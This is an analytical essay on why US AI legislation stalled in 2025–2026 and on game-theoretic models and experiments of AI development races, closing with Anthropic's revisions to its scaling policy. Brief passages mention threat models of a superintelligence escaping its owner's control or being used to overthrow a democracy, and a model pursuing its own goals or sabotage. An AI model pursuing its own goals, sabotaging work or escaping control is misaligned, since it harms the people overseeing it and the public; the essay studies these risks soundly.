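The economist Daron Acemoglu treated this as a general feature of politics. The Coase theorem holds that people who can bargain without cost and hold each other to the bargain will reach an efficient outcome, whoever has the legal rights at the start. For example, a factory can pay its neighbours to accept its smoke because a court will enforce the contract. Acemoglu's *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) argued that people with political power cannot make such contracts about their own future conduct, because no outside body can force them to comply, and that they therefore keep policies that benefit them at society's expense. The laboratory experiment in *The Political Coase Theorem* broadly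 supports this argument. Players reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even when they had to redistribute power to do so.

The main AI bargain in Congress had this weakness. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Large frontier developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and would have faced fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In return, the states would have lost the power to regulate how developers build models. Both the audits and the freeze on state laws would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

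The shared expiry date gave each side some protection, since neither could let the other's half lapse and keep its own. But no clause could stop a later Congress from repealing the audits early and keeping the freeze, or an administration from enforcing the audits weakly. The states would have given up a power they already had in exchange for federal protection that nobody could guarantee. In a letter that month, 203 state legislators from 42 states warned that the industry "will almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

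Compensation is even harder when the losers would lose power as well as money. Acemoglu and Robinson argued in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (2000) that a group which loses income but keeps its power has little reason to block change, because it can use that power to claim a share of the gains. A group without power cannot block change. The most likely opponents are therefore people who have power now and expect the reform to weaken it. Promising to compensate them doesn't solve the problem, because they could not enforce the promise after losing power.

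Acemoglu and Robinson (2002), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, argued that elites whose hold on power is under threat block change only if they face little competition. On this account, blocking change is too risky for elites with strong competitors, and secure elites can tolerate it. They used this to explain why the landed aristocracies of Russia and Austria-Hungary held back industry in the nineteenth century while Britain, Germany and the United States industrialised. A foreign threat can also make elites less inclined to block change.

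After the November elections, some incoming Democratic committee leaders in the House of Representatives were lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues. These leaders may well want an AI law, but the panel would let someone else write it. State legislators would also lose authority if Congress overrode their laws, although they have a separate reason to object if they think the federal rules are too weak.

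### Each further veto

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis developed the standard theory of how many people must agree to a change. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Each accepts only policies it prefers to the status quo, so a change is possible only if all of them prefer it.

In a simple example, strictness runs from 0 to 10 and present law is at 2. Each veto player has a favourite point and prefers whatever is closer to it. A House majority whose favourite is 6 will accept anything between 2 and 10, a Senate majority whose favourite is 4 anything between 2 and 6, and a president whose favourite is 3 anything between 2 and 4. All three can therefore agree on a rule between 2 and 4. If a committee chair whose favourite is 1 also has a veto, no change is possible, because the chair will accept only rules looser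 than present law, which the other three reject.

Adding a veto player can never widen the range of policies that everyone would accept, but it doesn't always narrow it. A second chair whose favourite was 5 would accept everything between 2 and 8, which already includes everything the House, Senate and president could agree on. So the effect of another veto depends on how far its holder's views are from the others'.

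Legislators can sometimes escape such a deadlock by putting several subjects in one bill, so that each side gets something it wants, but a broad bill must pass more committees. The Great American AI Act covered research funding, cybersecurity, school curricula and job training as well as frontier models, and would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Legislators then split it up. Eleven bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but by mid-September none had reached the floor. The rules for frontier models became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena quotes Obernolte calling the process "frustratingly slow".

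### Neither side got its law

In 2025 and 2026, Congress passed neither the preemption that many technology companies and the White House wanted nor the federal duties for frontier developers that AI safety advocates wanted.

Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, proposed a preemption provision in the 2025 budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. States that did not comply would have lost federal funds. *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025) recounts that Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, moved to strike the provision. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A later attempt to attach preemption to another unrelated bill also failed, and by March 2026 House Republican leaders were trying to add it to a package on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying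 to Enact Federal Preemption* (2026).

President Trump tried to get round Congress with an executive order on 11 December 2025. He told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and he made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money. A president can issue such an order without any other veto player's consent, but it cannot repeal a state law. By May 2026 the Justice Department had set up the task force, but the Commerce Department's review of state laws had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that would treat some state AI laws as already preempted. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of these measures was a statute.

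In March 2026 the White House gave Congress an outline for a statute, proposing that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). States would have kept their general consumer and fraud laws, their say over where companies build data centres, and control of their own AI purchases. Republicans held both chambers but needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, complained that the outline lacked strong accountability for AI companies.

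The Obernolte–Trahan draft tried to win over both sides by combining preemption with new duties. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act followed in July with a narrower bar on new state duties. After Democrats won the November elections, Trahan proposed that the act override only weaker state laws, but Obernolte had not agreed by 1 December. Her changes may satisfy the state legislators who opposed the freeze, but they give up the single national rule that companies wanted in return for accepting audits.

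The delay may also reflect a contest over who gives way first. Rodrik summarises a model by Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen in which two groups would both be better off ending a crisis, but whichever concedes first bears more of the burden, so each waits for the other while both suffer. Similarly, supporters and opponents of preemption might both prefer some federal law to none and still hold out for better terms. Democrats who waited for the midterms have strengthened their bargaining position, since from January their party will have a majority in the House and 56 seats in the Senate. But Republicans can also wait, because Democrats will still be four seats short of the 60 they need to end debate in the Senate and 11 short of the 67 they would need there to override a veto by Trump.

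Delay affects the two sides differently. While Congress was deadlocked, states kept passing AI laws, and Connecticut's legislature approved another in May 2026. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, said of the differing state laws that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). Companies that want a single national rule therefore have a reason to compromise. Advocates of federal duties have a different reason to hurry, because developers are releasing more capable models while the negotiations continue.

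### The case for waiting

People may oppose an AI law because they think legislators know too little to write a good one yet and that a bad one would last, rather than because they misunderstand their interests or want to protect an income. Ball gives the example of several early proposals that defined a frontier model by a threshold such as the computing power used to train it. Developers then began teaching models to reason through problems, using large amounts of further training after the initial stage. Many of the thresholds would have missed these models, which were plainly among the most capable. Ball would instead regulate the companies that build frontier models, because companies change more slowly than models do.

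A bad threshold can also remain in place after the reasons for it are gone. Companies hire staff to comply with a law and auditors build businesses on it, so some people who would have opposed it at the start later want to keep it. This is Ciccone's point about costs already paid. It supports the claim that useful reforms survive once in place, but it applies to harmful ones too.

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". Suppose that over the next ten years a rule would bring net benefits of $6 billion a year if AI proves dangerous and net costs of $4 billion a year if it doesn't. Suppose also that the two cases are equally likely and that everyone will know in a year which is true. If Congress passes a rule now that it can never repeal, the expected value is half of $60 billion minus half of $40 billion, or $10 billion. If it waits a year and acts only if AI proves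 dangerous, the expected value is half of $54 billion, or $27 billion, which is $17 billion more than if it acts now.

The answer changes if Congress can repeal the rule cheaply. The rule would then lose only $4 billion in the harmless case, so acting now would be worth $28 billion, slightly more than waiting. Even a permanent rule would be better than waiting if it would prevent more than $40 billion of harm in its first year in the dangerous case. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher helped develop the idea of option value in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), where it was a reason to delay projects that destroy natural areas. A developer also cannot recall a model it has released for anyone to download. So whether option value favours waiting to adopt the rule depends on which is harder to reverse, the rule or the harm.

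Waiting also helps only if Congress learns the missing facts in the meantime. It will learn more about what AI can do whether or not it acts, but it will find out whether audits catch dangerous flaws, or what they cost a small developer, only if some government requires audits. Fernandez and Rodrik's voters remain ignorant for the same reason. American states can supply some of this evidence by trying different rules. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, gave this as a reason for leaving them free to do so. A broad freeze on state laws would therefore weaken the case for waiting, because Congress would learn less while it waited.

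David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a difficulty now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people could change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. The dilemma only partly answers the argument for waiting, because early legislators really don't know what harm to prevent. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily correct if they turn out to be wrong.

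A law can be easier to correct if it sets the goal but leaves the method open. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI and lists Ball among its fellows, praised the FRONTIER Act for this reason. The act would set one standard, adequate protection against catastrophic risk, and license competing organisations to verify that it is met, using methods they can improve. The government could revoke the licence of an organisation that did poor work. This avoids writing a test into the statute that would soon be outdated, but it relies on officials who can tell when a verifier is doing bad work.

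Legislators can also set a date for reconsidering the whole law. A review clause requires somebody to re-examine the law by that date but leaves it in force, so opponents need a majority to end it. Under a sunset clause, the law ends on that date unless the legislature renews it. Its supporters must then win every vote again, and a single veto player can block renewal. The difference matters a great deal in a legislature with many veto players.

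A sunset clause can also discourage the investment that would make a law work. Fernandez and Rodrik showed that workers who would accept a permanent reform may reject a temporary one, because they would not have time to recover the cost of changing industries. An audit firm might decline to train specialists for a market that could vanish in three years. Yet Fiefia objected that the same three years was too long for the freeze on state laws, since "three years is a lifetime in AI". Congress could instead require a review of the audits after three years and end the freeze after one, but the companies that wanted the freeze would then have less reason to accept the audits.

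## Racing: why developers who want restraint do not go first

Lobbying, uncertainty and vetoes help to explain why no law makes AI developers slow down, but not why developers who say they want to slow down keep going. One reason is that a developer that stops alone may lose its customers, staff and lead, while the danger stays much the same because its rivals carry on. Researchers study such situations with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two simple games recur in the debate about AI, and they lead to different conclusions about a pause.

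### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

Suppose developers A and B must each decide whether to pause training for a year. In each cell below, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, developer A does better by continuing, whether developer B pauses or not. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if B continues. B is in the same position, so both continue and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both paused. More trust would not help, because A would continue even if it were certain that B would pause. A voluntary pause therefore fails unless something changes the payoffs, or the two developers face the choice repeatedly and can punish each other for breaking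 the pause.

| Trust dilemma | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A continues** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The trust dilemma, also called the stag hunt, swaps the 3s and the 4s. If B pauses, A now prefers to pause too. Both pausing is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but so is both continuing, since neither developer wants to be the only one that stops. If A thinks B will pause with probability q, pausing is worth 4q to A and continuing is worth 3q + (1 − q), so A will pause if q is more than one half. A believable promise or a good inspection could be enough to persuade A to pause.

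A race between two developers is a prisoner's dilemma if one that races while its rival has stopped can win a great deal at little risk to itself. It is a trust dilemma if the lone racer would probably ruin itself along with everybody else.

### How a close rival lowers the leader's safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built an early mathematical model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

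A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping all precautions adds only 1 to a team's score, so when μ is large, skill decides most races.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can win only by setting its own safety just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, because its AI would work with roughly that probability. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

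s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses as much safety as it can have without losing the race, which is s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e.

For example, if the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. The runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.3, but its expected payoff would be no higher than the 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5) it gets by losing. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8 instead, the runner-up could win with a level just under 0.5, which would give it a higher payoff than the 0.4 it would get by losing. With enmity at 1, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 70%.

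As in the race that Askell and colleagues described, the more capable team still wins, but its AI is more dangerous. A leading team that wants to be careful can be so only in proportion to its lead.

### More rivals, more enmity, more information

The table shows the chance of disaster that the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give when μ is 2.

| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
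|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity between teams raises the risk because a team loses more when a rival wins. Extra teams raise it for two reasons. First, cutting precautions leaves a team worse off only if it would have won anyway. With five equal teams, the chance of that is one in five instead of one in two, so each team has less to lose by cutting. Second, when capabilities are public, the best two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability than two teams on their own.

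As an exception, more teams make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters enough. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 6, for example, the risk falls from about 2% with two teams to about 0.5% with five.

The effect of information surprised the authors. In the table's examples, two teams that know nothing about capabilities choose complete safety, because a small cut in safety would seldom change the winner. If they can see each other's capabilities and are close, each knows that a small cut could decide the race. On this reasoning, publishing each developer's progress could be dangerous.

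Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager qualified this conclusion in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). In the earlier model, the highest score always wins. They assumed instead that a higher score only makes winning more likely, and found that rivals then cut precautions when they learn that they are close, but compete less when they learn that they are far apart. Either effect can be larger, so revealing capabilities may raise or lower the risk.

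### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In both of these models, developers choose their precautions once, but real developers watch each other and can change speed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied this case in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a paper dated 24 September, shortly after the heads of several AI companies spoke in favour of a slower pace.

Two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race), and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and public institutions, advances at a fixed rate g that is below the firms' top speed. A disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits is possible only once the more advanced firm passes the threshold. A firm's profits grow with its own capability and fall by a smaller amount as its rival's capability grows.

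Fudenberg and Koh describe a strategy for restraint that they call pacing. Two tied firms race while they are below the threshold, and once they reach it, they advance only as fast as it rises. If they are a little above it, both pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they race, because a long pause would mean giving up growth while the danger from their existing capabilities continued.

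The result depends on how dangerous it is to be above the threshold:

- At low risk, only racing is an equilibrium. Each firm also earns more when both race than when both pace.
- At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and the firms prefer pacing.
- At high risk, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

In the low-risk case the firms get what they want, but the public may not, because the firms in the model count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster. The intermediate case resembles a trust dilemma. In one of the paper's numerical examples, two tied firms each earn 0.40, measured against their initial rate of profit, if both hold back forever, and 0.345 if both race forever. But a firm with a small lead earns 0.340 if it holds back until its rival catches up while the rival races throughout. Going first reduces its profit by less than 2%, which is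 enough to deter it, although each firm would gain 16% if both held back.

In the model, faster safety research favours pacing but does not always eliminate the racing equilibrium. If the danger jumps to a constant level at the threshold, sufficiently fast safety progress makes that equilibrium disappear. But if the danger grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, and not too steeply, the equilibrium survives however close g comes to the firms' top speed. After one unit of time, firms that race from the threshold are 0.5 above it if g is 0.5, but only 0.05 above it if g is 0.95. As g rises, a racing firm's advantage over a pacing one and the danger from racing shrink together, so a firm that expects its rival to race still has reason to do the same.

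This result is about incentives, and faster safety research still makes the disaster itself less likely. Assuming a fixed g is also optimistic in one respect. If rushing firms move staff from safety research to product work, the threshold advances more slowly just as the firms are getting further ahead of it.

### People playing the race for money

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Of 471 people recruited online, 340 finished. They played in pairs, each acting for a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last, for an expected length of nine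 rounds.

Each player earned 1 unit a round if both were safe and 2 if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. Whoever had gone furthest at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it. But the winner, or both players in a tie, might suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the maximum risk, p, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe. The experimenters set p at 10%, 60% or 90%.

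These rules give the following expected payoffs to a player who makes the same choice in every round.

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Always unsafe** | (1 − p) × 121.6 | (1 − p) × 68 |

Two safe players split the prize and earn 1 unit in each of nine rounds, for a total of 50 + 9 = 59 each. Two unsafe players would have 50 + 18 = 68 each, but each has a probability p of losing it. Both players therefore do better by both being safe once p exceeds 1 − 59/68, or about 13%. The four payoffs produce different games as p rises.

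| Maximum risk p | Best choice | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Below 13% | Unsafe, and both gain when both choose it | No dilemma |
| 13% to 51% | Unsafe, though both would gain if both were safe | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 51% to 92% | The same as the rival | Trust dilemma |
| Above 92% | Safe, whatever the rival does | No dilemma |

A rise in danger can therefore move two developers from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma, even if their values and the prize stay the same.

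The table assumes that players choose once for the whole race. If they can switch, a player may gain a lot from a small amount of cheating. Suppose that in a nine-round race with p at 60%, one player is always safe and the other is unsafe only in the first round. The cheat wins by half a step, with a setback risk of less than 7%, and can expect about 103 units instead of 59. When a narrow lead wins the whole prize, an agreement has to prevent small violations as well as large ones.

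The experiment did not support the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. They expected less unsafe play at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but from the second round on, participants in both groups chose the unsafe option about 56% of the time. Willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task didn't predict unsafe play either. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, the share was 64%.

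The other findings come from analyses that the authors chose after seeing the results. The clearest is that people copied their rivals. Players who had just made a safe choice had 80% to 90% higher odds of making an unsafe one if their rival had just made an unsafe choice. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen safely in the previous round, each step a player was behind went with about 34% higher odds of an unsafe choice. This result was only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.048, where p is now the probability of so strong a result by chance), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the authors left out each player's first move. The pattern also did not hold for players who had just made an unsafe choice.

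Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster could harm rivals and bystanders. The finding about copying is still worth taking seriously because it fits many earlier experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas. If developers behave the same way, a developer that cuts its precautions will make others more likely to cut theirs.

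A team that included both researchers then gave the same game to language models. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, found that the share of unsafe moves over the first five rounds ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was at 33%. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54%, but its sequences of moves didn't resemble the human ones. A rival's last move was the best predictor of what people did, while GPT-5-nano responded most to the gap between the players. Individual people differed from one another much more than repeated runs of one model did.

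These percentages are weak evidence of how models would advise a company or a government in a real race. Pham and colleagues tested whether another, smaller model understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time. Its share of unsafe choices rose from 52% to 61% when the researchers showed it the arithmetic for the current round, though the game had not changed. A model's choices may therefore reflect confusion or the wording of the instructions as much as any strategy.

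### The dispute over which game states are in

Many American advocates of racing say that a US pause would only let China win. This describes a prisoner's dilemma if China would race whatever the United States did. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, replied that the case for racing undermines itself. They accepted its assumption that artificial superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. They also accepted that states understand this and care above all about their own survival.

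Katzke and Futerman then argued that, on these assumptions, a race threatens the survival of the states in it. A state that expects to lose may attack its rival's data centres before the work is finished. A system powerful enough to defeat a nuclear-armed state would be just as dangerous to its owner if the owner lost control of it. Even a controlled system would give whoever ran it enough power to overthrow a democracy from within. They concluded that each state would rather hold back if it expected the other to do so, which makes the situation a trust dilemma.

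One of their examples shows how easily such a state might still race. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. An agreement with inspections could reverse that decision, but only if it reduced the chance of China building one to below 10%.

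*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that no journal has reviewed, models a frontrunner and a laggard that each choose to race or pause, without assuming that either game applies. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Pausing for safety puts a developer at a disadvantage, but a frontrunner with a large enough lead can pause and still win. The result depends on the size of the lead, the advantage of winning, uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, and how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of a safe win.

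Four outcomes are possible. If a catastrophe would be bad enough, both states pause without needing to trust each other. If it would be somewhat less bad, they are in a trust dilemma. If the harm would be low, both race, especially when they are nearly level. In the fourth outcome, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races to catch up. The main change from *Racing to the Precipice* is that a catastrophe can be much worse than a rival's victory. In the earlier model, a catastrophe was no worse than a rival's victory for a team at maximum enmity, which left little reason for restraint.

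A simpler calculation shows how much the decision to race depends on how bad a state thinks a catastrophe would be. Suppose two equal states would each have an even chance of a safe win if both paused, while a state that raced alone would be sure to finish first but would run a 15% risk of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, a rival's win 0 and a catastrophe −C. Racing alone is then worth 0.85 − 0.15C, compared with 0.5 for a joint pause, so a state will keep to the pause only if C is greater than about 2.3. A government that considers a catastrophe twice as bad as victory is good will therefore break the agreement, but it would keep it if it considered a catastrophe three times as bad.

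Roussel and colleagues conceded that the conditions for a moratorium currently look limited, but argued that they are improving because researchers, governments and the public increasingly see superintelligence as dangerous. Two members of the team work at the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence in October 2025. The paper's evidence includes open letters and opinion polls, which show that many people are worried. But its model depends on what the leaders of two governments believe, and they may think their own programme is safer than the polls suggest.

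The two papers disagree less than their terms suggest. Katzke and Futerman assume a race so dangerous that it can only be a trust dilemma, while Roussel and colleagues let the level of danger vary. Neither paper can establish which game the United States and China are in, because that depends on beliefs that nobody outside the two governments can measure.

Disagreement about the risk can prevent restraint even if only one side is optimistic. In the experiment's game, suppose company A believes that p is 60% and company B believes that it is 10%. B expects to do better by being unsafe whatever A does, and even prefers joint unsafe play (61.2) to joint safety (59). A would like both to be safe, but it expects B to be unsafe, so it races too, because it expects 27.2 from racing and only 5.4 from restraint. Inspections would only confirm that B was racing. Evidence that changed B's mind about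 the danger could help. The same result follows if both companies believe that p is 60% but each wrongly thinks that the other believes it is 10%. In that case, a frank exchange of evidence might be enough.

### Verification, conditional commitment and penalties

In a trust dilemma, verification works by changing what each side expects, without changing the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman argued that it need not be perfect, because a state will hold back if it is confident enough that the other is doing the same, and it needs less confidence the worse a race is compared with joint restraint. The experiment's payoffs partly support this. A company needs to be at least 68% sure that its rival will be safe when p is 60%, but only 19% sure when p is 80%.

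But the required confidence also depends on how bad it is to be the only one who stopped. If a lone safe player lost 50 units instead of gaining 5.4, and the payoffs from joint safety and joint racing stayed the same, the company in the 60% case would need to be 88% sure. Katzke and Futerman assume that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, which would make losing terrible in this way. Their case for imperfect inspections therefore holds only if joint racing would be nearly as bad as losing.

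Inspectors may also learn too much. Katzke and Futerman cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argued that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman thought a superintelligence project would be an easier case, since it would need huge data centres and would look different from civilian AI. Such data centres are hard to hide, but it is more doubtful that the project would look different. Companies now sell their most capable general-purpose models to the public, and the early stages of a forbidden project might look like work on the next product.

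Pacing also depends on how quickly firms can verify each other's progress. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's game, each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed delay, so a firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead before the other can respond. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed and the delay is six months, the lead is worth three months of work at full speed. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing can therefore break down if the delay is too long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators follow their internal models before release.

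This is compatible with the finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because developers in the two models can use information in different ways. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn each other's capabilities before making a single choice, so they can use this knowledge only to decide how far to cut their precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep watching each other and can respond to a breach. Revealing whether a developer is keeping to an agreed pace may therefore be safer than publishing a ranking of who is closest to the goal.

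A conditional commitment is a promise to hold back if the rival does. If it is binding, and the rival can't gain a lead before the other side responds, the rival can no longer race alone and must choose between joint restraint and a joint race. This would work even in a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides prefer joint restraint to a joint race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can get a similar effect without a contract if each paces as long as both do, and races forever after any breach. The threat is believable at low and intermediate risk because racing is then the best response to a rival that races. But it supports a pause only if each firm earns more from joint pacing than from joint racing, and the firms can't return to pacing after a mistaken accusation. Katzke and Futerman doubted that any commitment could by itself restrain a state that thought its survival was at stake, so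 they relied more on verification.

Penalties change the payoffs directly. In the experiment's game with p at 30%, a player who is unsafe against a safe rival expects 85.1 units, compared with 59 if both are safe. If violators were always fined, a fine of more than 26.1 units would remove this temptation and turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. A fine of more than 42.2 units would make safety the better choice even against an unsafe rival, so neither player would need to trust the other. If inspectors caught only half of the violations, both fines would have to double.

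The smaller fine is almost a third of what the cheat expects to earn. The maximum first fine under New York's RAISE Act is very small by comparison, at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue, although a game's units don't translate into company accounts. Companies in one country can ask their legislature for a larger fine that applies to all of them. No court could reliably collect a fine from a great power, so if one government broke an agreement with another, the other would have to impose the penalty itself, for example through export controls or a return to racing.

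## What became of developers' promises to hold back

If AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, a company that promises to hold back regardless of what its rivals do will drop the promise once keeping it hurts the company. If they are in a trust dilemma, it will keep its promise as long as it believes its rivals are holding back too. Since 2023, frontier developers have published policies on when they would slow down. Their revisions to those policies, and their responses when their systems misbehaved in 2026, give some evidence of which dilemma they face.

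### Anthropic's promise of 2023

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by how dangerous they were, and gave each level its own security and testing requirements. Its model at the time, Claude 2, was at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it became able to build them before it could meet the requirements for their level.

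Anthropic's policy included a safety margin. The company would test a model after every fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure of training that counts better methods as well as more computing power. It aimed to trigger a warning at a sixth of the level it considered dangerous. A model just below the warning level at one test could reach four times that level by the next, but it would still be at only two-thirds of the dangerous level when training stopped.

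To avoid a "race to the bottom", Anthropic also wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It envisaged loosening the restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said it was adopting the policy unilaterally and called the pause commitment perhaps its most notable part.

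But Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, and no outsider could enforce it. The second version, of October 2024, widened the exception. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have pressed the US government to act. So the promise had depended on what rivals did for 16 months before Anthropic dropped it, though few people noticed.

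Anthropic's requirements did affect what it built. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, including software that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. That month it also narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by employees with access to the model. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the danger it had in mind came from large numbers of users. That may be right, but the change made the standard easier to meet just as it took effect.

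### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its promise to hold back. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the outcome. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry, and said of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

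In a separate announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models had come out. Federal politics had turned against regulation. Some of the stricter safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic had met the ASL-3 requirements at reasonable cost but doubted it could do the same at higher levels.

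One of the old thresholds also appears to have been getting close. According to Anthropic's change log (2026), the company decided on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the level at which a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Crossing that threshold would have required the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

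The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what rivals do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
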